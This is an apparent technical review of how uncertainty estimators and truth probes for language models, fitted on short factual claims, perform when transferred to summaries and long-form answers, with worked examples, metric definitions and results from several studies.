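# Transferring uncertainty estimators from short factual claims to summarisation and question answering

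## What is being transferred, and what counts as a longer text

An uncertainty estimator is a method that scores how likely a language model's output, or part of it, is to be wrong. Developers use the scores to decide which answers to show a user and which to send to a person for checking. Many estimators must first be fitted to examples marked right or wrong. Short facts are the quickest to mark, while finding every error in a page of free text takes much longer. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the effort of marking long text as a reason to fit an estimator on short benchmark answers and then try it on open-ended writing.

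Suppose an uncertainty estimator for a language model is fitted on atomic claims, which are statements containing one fact that is true or false by itself. "Paris is the capital of France" is an example, and anyone with an atlas can label it. The estimator gives this claim a confidence of 0.97. The model then reads a news article and writes a three-sentence summary, and the estimator gives the summary 0.97 as well. The summary might contain eight facts, seven of them right. One of the eight might be true but missing from the article. The fitting data included neither situation, so it is unclear what the second 0.97 refers to.

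Researchers call this difference between the data used to fit an estimator and the data it is applied to a distribution shift. A test on the same kind of data as the fitting data is in-distribution, and a test on another kind is out-of-distribution. How much the score worsens depends on the kind of estimator and on which of several changes "longer" refers to.

### Four families of estimator

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The simplest estimators read these numbers off. Maximum sequence probability, or MSP, uses the probability of the whole output, usually as a negative logarithm:

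$$U_{\text{MSP}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities. But every token adds to the sum, so a long output looks more uncertain than a short one regardless of content. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, warn that raw values are therefore not comparable across inputs or tasks. A common fix is to divide the sum by $T$. Another problem is that many sentences can express the same meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that a token-level probability mixes this variation in phrasing with real doubt about the content.

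A second family of estimators measures agreement between samples. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and checks whether the answers match. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses semantic entropy, which groups answers that entail each other and computes the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. If all the samples fall into one group, the entropy is zero. These methods need several runs of the model for every question, and they fail when the model repeats the same mistake each time.

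The model can also state its own confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates numeric statements ("80%") from linguistic ones, where the evaluator infers confidence from hedges such as "probably". Stated numbers tend to be too high. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for a confidence with each answer to a set of school mathematics problems. It gave 98.8% on average and was right 65% of the time. Prompting alone does not reliably fix this, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), but developers can also train the model to state better numbers, for instance by penalising the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness.

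Probes make up the last family. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal signals whether its output is correct. The usual signal is the hidden state, the vector that the model computes for a token at one of its layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, feed the model short statements about cities, chemical symbols, inventors and the like, each with a true or false label. They keep the hidden state $h$ of the final token at one middle layer, since that position has access to everything before it. Then they fit a classifier to the pairs of vectors and labels. In the simplest case this is logistic regression,

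$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the fitting sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Some classifiers return only a distance from the boundary between true and false. For these Bao and colleagues add Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns the distance into a probability. Other probes read the model's attention pattern or its token probabilities, and Srey and colleagues compare 19 such choices of input.

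Probes always need fitting, and Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that they typically need specially annotated data. Stated confidence needs fitting only when a developer trains the model to state better numbers. What a method learns from its fitting data may not hold on other data. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes an early case from 2022, when researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's models to predict whether they would succeed on a question. The predictions were satisfactory overall but poor on novel tasks.

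Raw token probabilities and sample agreement have no fitted weights. They can still do badly on long text, but that is because the signal itself is weak there, not because of anything learned from short facts. Using these scores can still introduce fitted values. To turn MSP into a confidence between 0 and 1, Hobelsberger and colleagues cut off the raw values at the 98th percentile of the evaluation set and rescaled the rest, using the smallest value and that cut-off as endpoints. A confidence of 0.8 would therefore correspond to a different raw probability on summaries than on trivia questions. A threshold such as "show anything above 0.9" is also fitted if somebody chose it using short answers.

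### What "longer" can mean

The move from short facts to summaries bundles together four changes that can also occur separately.

The prompt may grow because it now contains a document, the output may grow, and the output may contain more claims, which is related to its length but not the same thing. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) includes a one-sentence summary about a man and a child killed when a light aircraft came down on a Portuguese beach, which a checker could split into four or five atomic claims. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses as its example a medical abstract whose conclusion is only a little shorter but makes one claim, that statins taken before bypass surgery seem to reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards.

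The fourth change concerns the standard of truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is judged against the world, but some answers are judged against a supplied text. An example in *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) gives a story about a fictional woman called Jessica on her birthday, then asks how old she would be. The answer "80" is right because the story gives that number. Agreement with a supplied text is called faithfulness, and an output can be faithful without being true, or the reverse.

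Five datasets recur in the studies of transfer, and they sit at different points on this grid. The input lengths below come from the papers that introduced the datasets, except for CNN/DailyMail, whose length comes from the XSum paper by Narayan and colleagues. The answer lengths are averages from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026). The entries on claims are rough and based on the format of the answers.

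| Dataset | What the prompt contains | Average answer, in words | Claims per answer | What the answer should agree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | A question of about 14 words | 2.3 | One | The world |
| CoQA | A passage of about 271 words and the conversation so far | 2.5 | Usually one | The passage |
| PubMedQA | A question and a medical abstract of about 239 words, without its conclusion | 37.1 | One or a few | The conclusion that the abstract's authors drew |
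| XSum | A BBC article of about 431 words | 20.9 | Several, in one sentence | The article |
| CNN/DailyMail | A news article of about 650 to 760 words | 54.4 | Several, over nearly four sentences | The article |

CoQA is the dataset most likely to mislead, because it pairs a long input with a very short answer. If an estimator still works when transferred from TriviaQA to CoQA, that shows it can handle a passage in the prompt, but is no evidence of how it handles long answers. Stacey and colleagues sort their datasets by answer length alone, so they place CoQA in their short group, where answers average 2.1 words, compared with 37.5 in the long group.

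A longer prompt need not make the task harder either. The model in *Semantic Uncertainty* answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly, compared with 50.6% of the TriviaQA ones, although CoQA has the longer prompts. Datasets with similar average answer lengths can also differ in how much those lengths vary. TriviaQA answers are nearly all single words or very short phrases, while CoQA mixes these with longer ones. Correcting for length had a large effect on the entropy scores for CoQA and none for TriviaQA.

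Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* as a reading test, with evidence documents that average 2,895 words, but uncertainty studies often leave the documents out and make the model answer from memory. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) uses this closed-book form, and the prompt in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) gives the model a sample question and the question itself, with no document. The table also treats TriviaQA as closed-book. If a study kept the documents, TriviaQA would belong in a different row.

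The last column simplifies the two summarisation sets. Evaluators often compare a summary with a human-written reference, and the results depend on the choice of correctness function, the procedure that labels outputs right or wrong. *XL-Sum* (2021) explains that CNN/DailyMail makes its references by merging the bullet-point highlights published with each article, while XSum uses the article's opening line as the reference and gives the model only the rest. An XSum reference can therefore contain a fact that the model never saw. Narayan and colleagues find that 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the source article, compared with 17% for both halves of CNN/DailyMail. Much of this will be paraphrase, but a faithful summary can still lose marks against such a reference.

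None of the five datasets combines a short prompt with a long answer. Srey and colleagues test this combination by asking models to write up to 512 tokens about a person, a city or a film from a simple request, without a source document. Going from TriviaQA to CNN/DailyMail changes the prompt, the output, the number of claims and the standard of truth at once, so if the estimator then does worse, it is unclear which change is responsible. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own levels of shift, which mix response length with task, domain and difficulty.

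### Ranking errors and matching error rates

Two different demands hide in the phrase "a good uncertainty score". Geng and colleagues speak of relative and absolute confidence. A relative score only has to put right answers above wrong ones, and this ability is called discrimination. An absolute score also has to mean what it says, so that claims with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. That is calibration:

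$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates how far a set of scores departs from this. The evaluator sorts $n$ outputs into $B$ bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

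with $n_b$ the number of outputs in bin $b$. Zero is ideal, and the value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in output $i$, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is again better. The score measures calibration and discrimination together, so a change in the score alone is not enough to tell which of them changed.

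AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right output has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, also depends only on the order. The evaluator discards outputs one by one, the most uncertain first, and plots the average correctness of those that remain. The area under this curve is then set against the area for random discarding and the area for an oracle that always discards the worst output next:

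$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{estimator}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 0 is chance level, 1 matches the oracle, and a negative value is worse than chance. PRR can use partial scores, such as counting a summary as 0.7 correct, while AUROC requires each output to be labelled right or wrong.

An invented example shows that an estimator can meet one of the two demands and fail the other. Of ten claims taken from a set of summaries, six are right and four are wrong. Estimator A gives every right claim 0.98 and every wrong claim 0.93. Estimator B gives every claim 0.60, regardless of its content.

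| Measure | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PRR | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ECE | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Estimator A ranks perfectly. All its scores fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.96 and the accuracy 0.60, and the difference is the ECE of 0.36. A developer who had settled on a threshold of 0.9 for short facts would let all ten claims through, the four false ones included. A threshold of 0.95 would separate them without a mistake, but to find it the developer needs labelled claims from summaries, which are the expensive labels that the transfer was supposed to save. Estimator B has perfect calibration and is useless for picking out errors. (Its PRR of 0 assumes that the evaluator breaks ties at random.)

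Real results are less stark. In tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, MSP ranked TriviaQA answers well, with an AUROC of 0.841, and had an ECE of 0.147. On the mathematics problems, AUROC and ECE favoured different estimators. MSP had a higher AUROC than a hybrid of token probability and sample agreement (0.838 against 0.786), but the hybrid had the lower ECE (0.081 against 0.104). These gaps are modest and come from one small model, and both ECE figures in the comparison depend on how the team rescaled the raw scores.

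Researchers worried about calibration under distribution shift before today's language models existed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images, text and online advertising data. They found that calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training set, even after a correction that worked well on unshifted data.

Most studies that carry estimators from short answers to long ones measure ranking. Stacey and colleagues report PRR, and Bao and colleagues use AUROC for their tests on negated and combined statements. Fewer studies also measure calibration. Bao and colleagues add ECE and the Brier score for question answering, and Srey and colleagues report ECE beside AUROC. If PRR falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the estimator has become much worse at finding errors. That drop doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 used to mean 80%,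 or what it means now. Any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC and PRR unchanged but can raise or lower ECE. So a claim that an estimator "lost its calibration" on longer text needs calibration figures for both the short and the longer text.

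## How longer text changes an uncertainty score

A longer output can worsen an uncertainty estimator's ranking of errors, its calibration, or both. Which of these worsens depends partly on how the estimator combines token signals into one score, and partly on how the longer text differs from the data used to fit the estimator. The examples below use invented round numbers.

### Multiplying token probabilities

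The probability behind MSP shrinks quickly as an output grows. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A three-token answer then gets $0.9^3 = 0.73$, while a 54-token summary gets $0.9^{54} = 0.003$. Even at 0.98 per token, the summary would get 0.34. A developer who kept a threshold of 0.5 chosen for trivia answers would reject the summary in both cases.

Length normalisation, the common fix of dividing MSP's sum by $T$, amounts to taking the $T$-th root of the product of the token probabilities:

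$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)^{1/T}$$

In the illustration, the short answer and the summary now both score 0.9. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) compared scores with and without this step on translation and speech recognition, and normalising helped in every case but one. However, the normalised score is no longer the probability of anything, as *MARS* (2024) points out, so 0.9 does not mean that the summary has a 90% chance of being right. The score also gives every token the same weight.

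Normalisation can also overcorrect, making longer outputs look too certain instead of too uncertain. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) plots uncertainty against output length for translations, XSum summaries and solutions to school mathematics problems, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. MSP uncertainty rose with length, as expected. Perplexity, which is the inverse of the normalised probability above, fell with length, and so did the average entropy per token.

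Some of the link between length and uncertainty is informative, because length can help predict quality. In mathematics, longer solutions are more often wrong. A baseline in *TokUR* (2025) that ranks solutions by length alone was competitive on all three datasets, while normalising for length lowered the AUROC of both the plain log-likelihood and TokUR's own score. Vashurin and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on their mathematics problems fell with length. Summary quality on XSum rose slightly with length, and translation quality hardly changed.

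Their correction therefore treats the tasks differently. For translation they fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty $u$ from length $|y|$, and keep only what the line leaves unexplained:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha |y| + \beta)$$

Fitting a line from length to uncertainty score, to remove the trend, requires outputs but no labels. For summaries and mathematics, the method also fits a line from length to quality and uses it to restore the part of the trend that reflects real errors. This second line requires quality labels from the new task, which a developer transferring an estimator from short facts may not have.

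The benefit of normalisation is hard to predict. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, switching from MSP to perplexity raised the PRR from 0.107 to 0.408 on SamSum, a set of chat dialogues to summarise, but cut it from 0.329 to 0.076 on CNN/DailyMail.

Estimators based on agreement between samples avoid token arithmetic, but the chance that two samples fully agree still shrinks as the text makes more claims. Suppose a summary makes eight claims and a second sample repeats each with a probability of 0.9, independently. The two summaries then match in full only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), even though the model is fairly consistent about every fact. This may partly explain why semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.479 on TriviaQA and only 0.016 on XSum in the same tests. Another likely reason is that the models that judge whether two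 texts mean the same thing were often trained on shorter texts, a weakness that Vashurin and colleagues mention.

### Averaging over tokens

Many estimators give each token a score $u_t$ and then combine the scores. *HD-NDEs* (2025) lists the two simplest ways as baselines, the average and the maximum:

$$U_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t \qquad\qquad U_{\text{max}} = \max_t u_t$$

Averaging token scores dilutes a local error more as the text gets longer. For example, if three wrong tokens each score 0.9 and every other token scores 0.05, the average is 0.475 in a six-token claim but 0.09 in a 60-token answer. A 60-token answer with no errors would average 0.05. The wrong tokens score the same in both texts, but a threshold of 0.3 catches the error only in the short claim.

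Correct tokens don't always score 0.05, so lowering the threshold to 0.07 wouldn't reliably fix this. The tokens of a correct answer full of unusual names might average 0.10, which would rank it as more uncertain than the answer with the error. Averaging over long text therefore harms discrimination as well as calibration.

The same thing happens inside a probe that reads an average of hidden states. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$,

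$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

which means that averaging the hidden states first gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Three bad tokens have a twentieth of the say in a 60-token answer and half of it in a six-token claim.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes the problem for token probabilities: a model can be rightly confident about articles and other grammatical words, while the tokens that matter for a factual answer are the names. The exception in Malinin and Gales's tests probably has a similar cause. It occurred in translations where the models had to copy text, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that they fail to copy. The ensemble disagrees sharply at such a token, and normalising hides the disagreement.

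One remedy is to train a small network on the whole sequence of scores, in order. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, and gives the example "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country". (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.) A measure of how widely the model's internal signals spread jumps at "Portugal" and then settles, so both the average and the last token's score miss the error. The network can learn to recognise such a spike, but it also has more fitted parameters, which may depend on the kind of text in its training data.

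### Taking the maximum

The maximum keeps the spike, however long the output is. Its weakness is that every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a correct token crosses the threshold with probability $a$, and tokens are independent, the chance that a fully correct output of $T$ tokens sets off an alarm is

$$1 - (1-a)^T$$

For example, if the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per token and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is about 2% over 20 tokens and 39% over 500. To get back to 2% over 500 tokens, the developer would have to cut the rate per token to about 0.004%, and a threshold that strict will miss more real errors.

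The 39% is probably too high because tokens aren't independent. If the false alarms came in runs of five neighbouring tokens, for instance whenever the model writes a rare surname, the rate per token would still be 0.1%, but there would be only a fifth as many separate events. The chance of at least one false alarm over 500 tokens would then drop to about 10%, which is still about five times the 2% calculated for the short output assuming independence.

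Pooling several of the worst tokens is a compromise between averaging all tokens and using only the worst one. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the five tokens with the lowest probabilities in each reasoning step and averages their hidden states, giving more weight to the less probable ones, to limit the influence of a single outlier. But five tokens are most of a short claim and only 1% of a 500-token answer, so the method works much like an average on short claims and more like a maximum on long answers.

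### A changed base rate

An estimator that flags longer outputs more often may be right, since longer outputs often contain more errors. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers about a passage and texts written from data tables. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicts with the source or has no support in it. Among responses by Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth contained such a stretch, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

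The share of wrong outputs is the base rate, and a fitted estimator builds the base rate of its fitting data into its scores. Let $s$ be its probability that a claim is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of false claims in the fitting data. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ measures how much more common the observed signal is among false claims than among true ones. Suppose the new data have a different share $\pi'$ but the signal behaves as before. Then $\Lambda$ stays the same, and the right score $s'$ follows by swapping one base rate for the other:

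$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}$$

For example, an estimator fitted on a balanced set, where half the claims are false, might give a claim a 0.8 probability of being false. The odds are 4 and the prior odds are 1, so $\Lambda = 4$. If only 5% of the claims in the new summaries are false, the prior odds are $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$. The new odds are $4/19 \approx 0.21$, or a probability of about 0.17.

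The probability that a claim with a given uncertainty score is false depends on how common false claims are. Suppose an estimator gives a score of 0.8 to 40% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, 200 false claims and 50 true ones get that score, so 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are false. If only 50 of the 1,000 are false, 20 false claims and 95 true ones get that score, and the share that is false drops to about 17%.

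The correction can lower high scores sharply. With the same two base rates, 0.5 becomes 0.05, 0.95 becomes 0.5 and 0.99 becomes 0.84. But it keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A developer who only wants to send the worst-scoring tenth of claims to a checker doesn't need to correct the scores.

Balanced fitting sets are convenient for training, so the base rate will probably fall when an estimator is applied to single claims from real summaries. For whole answers, the base rate can rise. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.5 that was right for the shortest fifth of the RAGTruth responses should be 0.94 for the longest fifth.

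A base rate that changes with length can also make an estimator look better than it is. On the Llama 2 13B responses, the number of tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 estimators that Agnimo and colleagues tested. Within groups of similar length, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. MSP did better on Mistral 7B responses, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every length group, but it was near or below chance on both Llama models.

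### A changed relation between signals and correctness

The Bayes correction assumes that $\Lambda$ stays the same. This fails if the signal that marked false claims in the fitting data means something else in the new data. For example, a probe fitted on short facts that a model recalled from memory might learn to associate unfamiliar names with errors. In a summary, an unfamiliar name may be correctly copied from the article.

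The next table extends the example. The estimator gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.4, and both match the error rates in the fitting data.

| | Fitting data | New data, only the base rate differs | New data, the signal has lost its meaning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| False claims that score 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| True claims that score 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
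| Error rate among claims scoring 0.8 | 80% | 17% | 5% |
| Error rate among claims scoring 0.4 | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, a developer can replace 0.8 with 0.17 and 0.4 with 0.03, and the scores are as useful as before. In the last column, the correct replacement for both scores is 0.05, so they can no longer be used to rank claims. If 40% of the true claims and only 10% of the false ones scored 0.8, the ranking would even be reversed, with claims scoring 0.8 less likely to be false than those scoring 0.4.

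A developer cannot distinguish these two cases by measuring ECE only on the new data, because raw scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are far too high in both. Measuring AUROC can distinguish them, but it requires enough labelled outputs from the new task. Stacey and colleagues conclude from their tests that hidden states still contain the information after a shift, but that its relation to correctness changes, especially for long outputs.

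*Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that models that predict how many errors a machine translation contains penalise longer translations too heavily. Human ratings show about the same density of errors at every length. Larger models had the same bias, which suggested that the training data was the cause. The researchers had to retrain the scorer to predict errors per unit of length, which they then multiplied by the length, to reduce the bias for texts of more than three segments.

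### Errors that lead to more errors

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so whether a token or claim is right can depend on earlier ones. The discussion so far has ignored this dependence. After the model writes a wrong name, a sentence that fits that name may be quite predictable, and the token probabilities go back up.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed token probabilities for RAGTruth responses by four open models and grouped the tokens of each marked hallucination by their position in it. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucination from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median hallucination is six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguishes most hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

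The earlier averaging example, in which three wrong tokens all score 0.9, is therefore also too optimistic. Snel and Oh also report that detection at the first token varied heavily between responses. Their data concern tokens within one error, so they don't show how confident a model is when a later claim builds on an earlier false one.

*Unconditional Truthfulness* starts from a simplified case in which each token is either true (T) or false (F) and depends only on the token before it. The law of total probability then gives

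$$P(y_i = T) = P(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = T)\,P(y_{i-1} = T) + P(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = F)\,\bigl(1 - P(y_{i-1} = T)\bigr)$$

Vazhentsev and colleagues treat the probability that the model assigns at each step as $P(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = T)$, because the model continues as if everything so far were correct. The estimator can reuse $P(y_{i-1} = T)$ from the previous step, but it still needs $P(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = F)$, the probability that a step is correct when the previous one was wrong.

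Suppose the first token has a 0.3 chance of being true, the model reports 0.95 for each later token, and the chance of recovery (a true token following a false one) is 0.02. The second token is then true with probability $0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.7 = 0.299$, and the tenth with probability 0.29. The average reported probability across the ten tokens is much higher, at 0.885.

Real text has no such simple rule, so Vazhentsev and colleagues learn the dependence from examples. Their method, Trainable Attention-Based Dependency or TAD, predicts a confidence for each token by linear regression from three kinds of input:

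- the attention weights from the current token to as many as ten earlier tokens, in all layers
- the model's probabilities for the current token and these earlier tokens
- the confidence that TAD has already given to the earlier tokens.

During fitting, the target for every token is the quality of the whole answer, measured against a reference, so a correct word in a bad answer counts as bad. TAD also needs its own earlier predictions as inputs, so it is fitted twice. A simpler first version uses only the token probabilities, and its predictions become inputs for the final version. The uncertainty of an answer is one minus the average confidence of its tokens.

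In one example, Llama 3.1 8B is asked to name the most spoken language in the world that is not an official language of the United States. It assigns a low probability to its first word, "Spanish", and high probabilities to the rest of the sentence. The answer's uncertainty is 0.06 when computed from the raw probabilities and 0.75 when computed with TAD.

The next table gives the PRR on Llama 3.1 8B when TAD is fitted and tested on the same dataset. The PRR calculation stops at the point where half the outputs are discarded. The last column gives the highest PRR on each dataset among 20 methods other than MSP and TAD.

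| Dataset | Task | MSP | TAD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summaries | 0.303 | 0.550 | 0.528 |
| SamSum | Summaries | 0.107 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summaries | 0.329 | 0.444 | 0.380 |
| MedQUAD | Medical questions, long answers | 0.091 | 0.624 | 0.547 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about common misconceptions, long answers | 0.314 | 0.463 | 0.462 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage, short answers | 0.262 | 0.392 | 0.423 |
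| SciQ | Science questions, short answers | 0.459 | 0.488 | 0.581 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, short answers | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.594 |

TAD's gain over MSP is largest on MedQUAD and SamSum, two of the sets with longer outputs, and small on SciQ. This fits the idea that dependence matters more as text grows, but it is limited evidence because TAD has also learned from labelled examples of each task and MSP has not. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a version that makes one prediction for the whole answer, without the step-by-step confidence. It averaged 0.511 over seven datasets, compared with 0.538 for the full method, so most of the advantage over MSP seems to come from training on the right task. TAD's performance also depends heavily on how it combines its token scores. Summing their logarithms instead of averaging the scores lowers the PRR on SamSum from 0.535 to 0.208.

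The team also tested TAD on datasets it had not been fitted on. When it was fitted on several question-answering sets and tested on another, it averaged 0.434 against 0.419 for MSP. It did better than MSP on the three sets with short answers but worse on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. When it was fitted on question answering and tested on summaries and translations, it averaged 0.107 against 0.299 for MSP. Its score on CNN/DailyMail was −0.103, slightly worse than discarding summaries at random, compared with 0.444 when the fitting data came from that set. Evidently, attention and probability did not relate to errors in summaries as they did in short answers, which is the changed relation described above.

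One competing method, SATRMD, which measures how far an output's hidden states lie from those in the fitting data, averaged 0.323 in the same test. This is above MSP, which contradicts the statement in the paper's text that all the fitted methods scored below MSP. SATRMD's PRR on CNN/DailyMail was 0.482 after fitting on question answering and 0.248 after fitting on CNN/DailyMail. It is odd that fitting on a different task worked better, and one such result on one language model is weak evidence.

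### What recalibration can repair

A developer with a few labelled outputs from the new task can recalibrate, which means fitting a simple curve from the old scores to new probabilities. This works best for a changed base rate, because the Bayes correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, so the developer has only one number to estimate. A small sample can still give a poor estimate. Among 100 labelled claims with a true error rate of 5%, the developer might by chance find two or nine false ones. An old score of 0.8 would then become 0.08 or 0.28 instead of 0.17.

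Recalibration corrects the scale of scores computed as products, averages or maxima over tokens if the new outputs are all about equally long. If they range from one sentence to a page, a single calibration curve will give probabilities that are too high for some outputs and too low for others, and the developer has to include length in the fit, as Vashurin and colleagues do. Recalibration can't recover an error signal lost by averaging it with ordinary tokens, or improve the maximum's tradeoff between false alarms and missed errors. Scoring shorter pieces helps with both problems, but the developer then has to combine the claim scores into one probability for the answer.

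Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores can't repair a changed relation between signals and correctness, so the developer has to refit the estimator on the new task or choose another signal. When one error leads to others, recalibration can make the average confidence match the average error rate, but the later wrong tokens will still look like correct ones. To find them, the estimator has to take the earlier tokens into account, and TAD's results on summaries suggest that it has to be trained on summaries to learn how to do this.

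## Truth probes trained on single statements and tested on questions and summaries

When fitted on question answering, TAD ranked CNN/DailyMail summaries slightly worse than chance. It uses attention weights and token probabilities, and a probe on hidden states might do better. Bao and colleagues fitted such probes on statements as short as "The salmon is a fish" and tested them on negated and combined statements, exam and trivia questions, questions about a passage, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They conclude that the probes generalise well, at least in capable models.

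### Looking for a truth direction

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so each statement becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Several research groups have found that the points for true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is called the truth direction. If a model used the same direction for every kind of text, a probe fitted on single statements about salmon would also work on summaries.

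The training statements cover six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical element symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries, and Spanish words with their English translations. Most statements have a negated version with the opposite label. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) took their data from the same collection and counted 5,202 statements, including negations.

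To choose a layer, Bao and colleagues compared the variance between the true and false groups with the variance inside each group, and kept the layer with the highest ratio. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12 of 32, counting from zero. Llama 2 7B had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations. They then fitted four kinds of probe to the hidden state of the final token:

- Logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers.
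- A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with three hidden layers. It follows the design of SAPLMA, a probe that also appears in later transfer tests.
- A mass-mean probe, which takes its direction from the two group averages, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.
- A linear support vector machine, or SVM, which places the boundary so that the gap between the groups is as wide as possible, combined with Platt scaling.

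A flexible enough probe might find a pattern in any set of labelled points. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, trained the probes on 70% of the animal statements and tested them on the other 30%. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the SVM, 0.52 for the perceptron and 0.58 for mass-mean. With the real weights, all four reached 1.0. So the probes depend on what the model learned in training, although 1.0 is an in-distribution result on one easy topic.

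### Negated statements

For the negation test, Bao and colleagues trained the probes on a topic's affirmative statements and tested them on its negated statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
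| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

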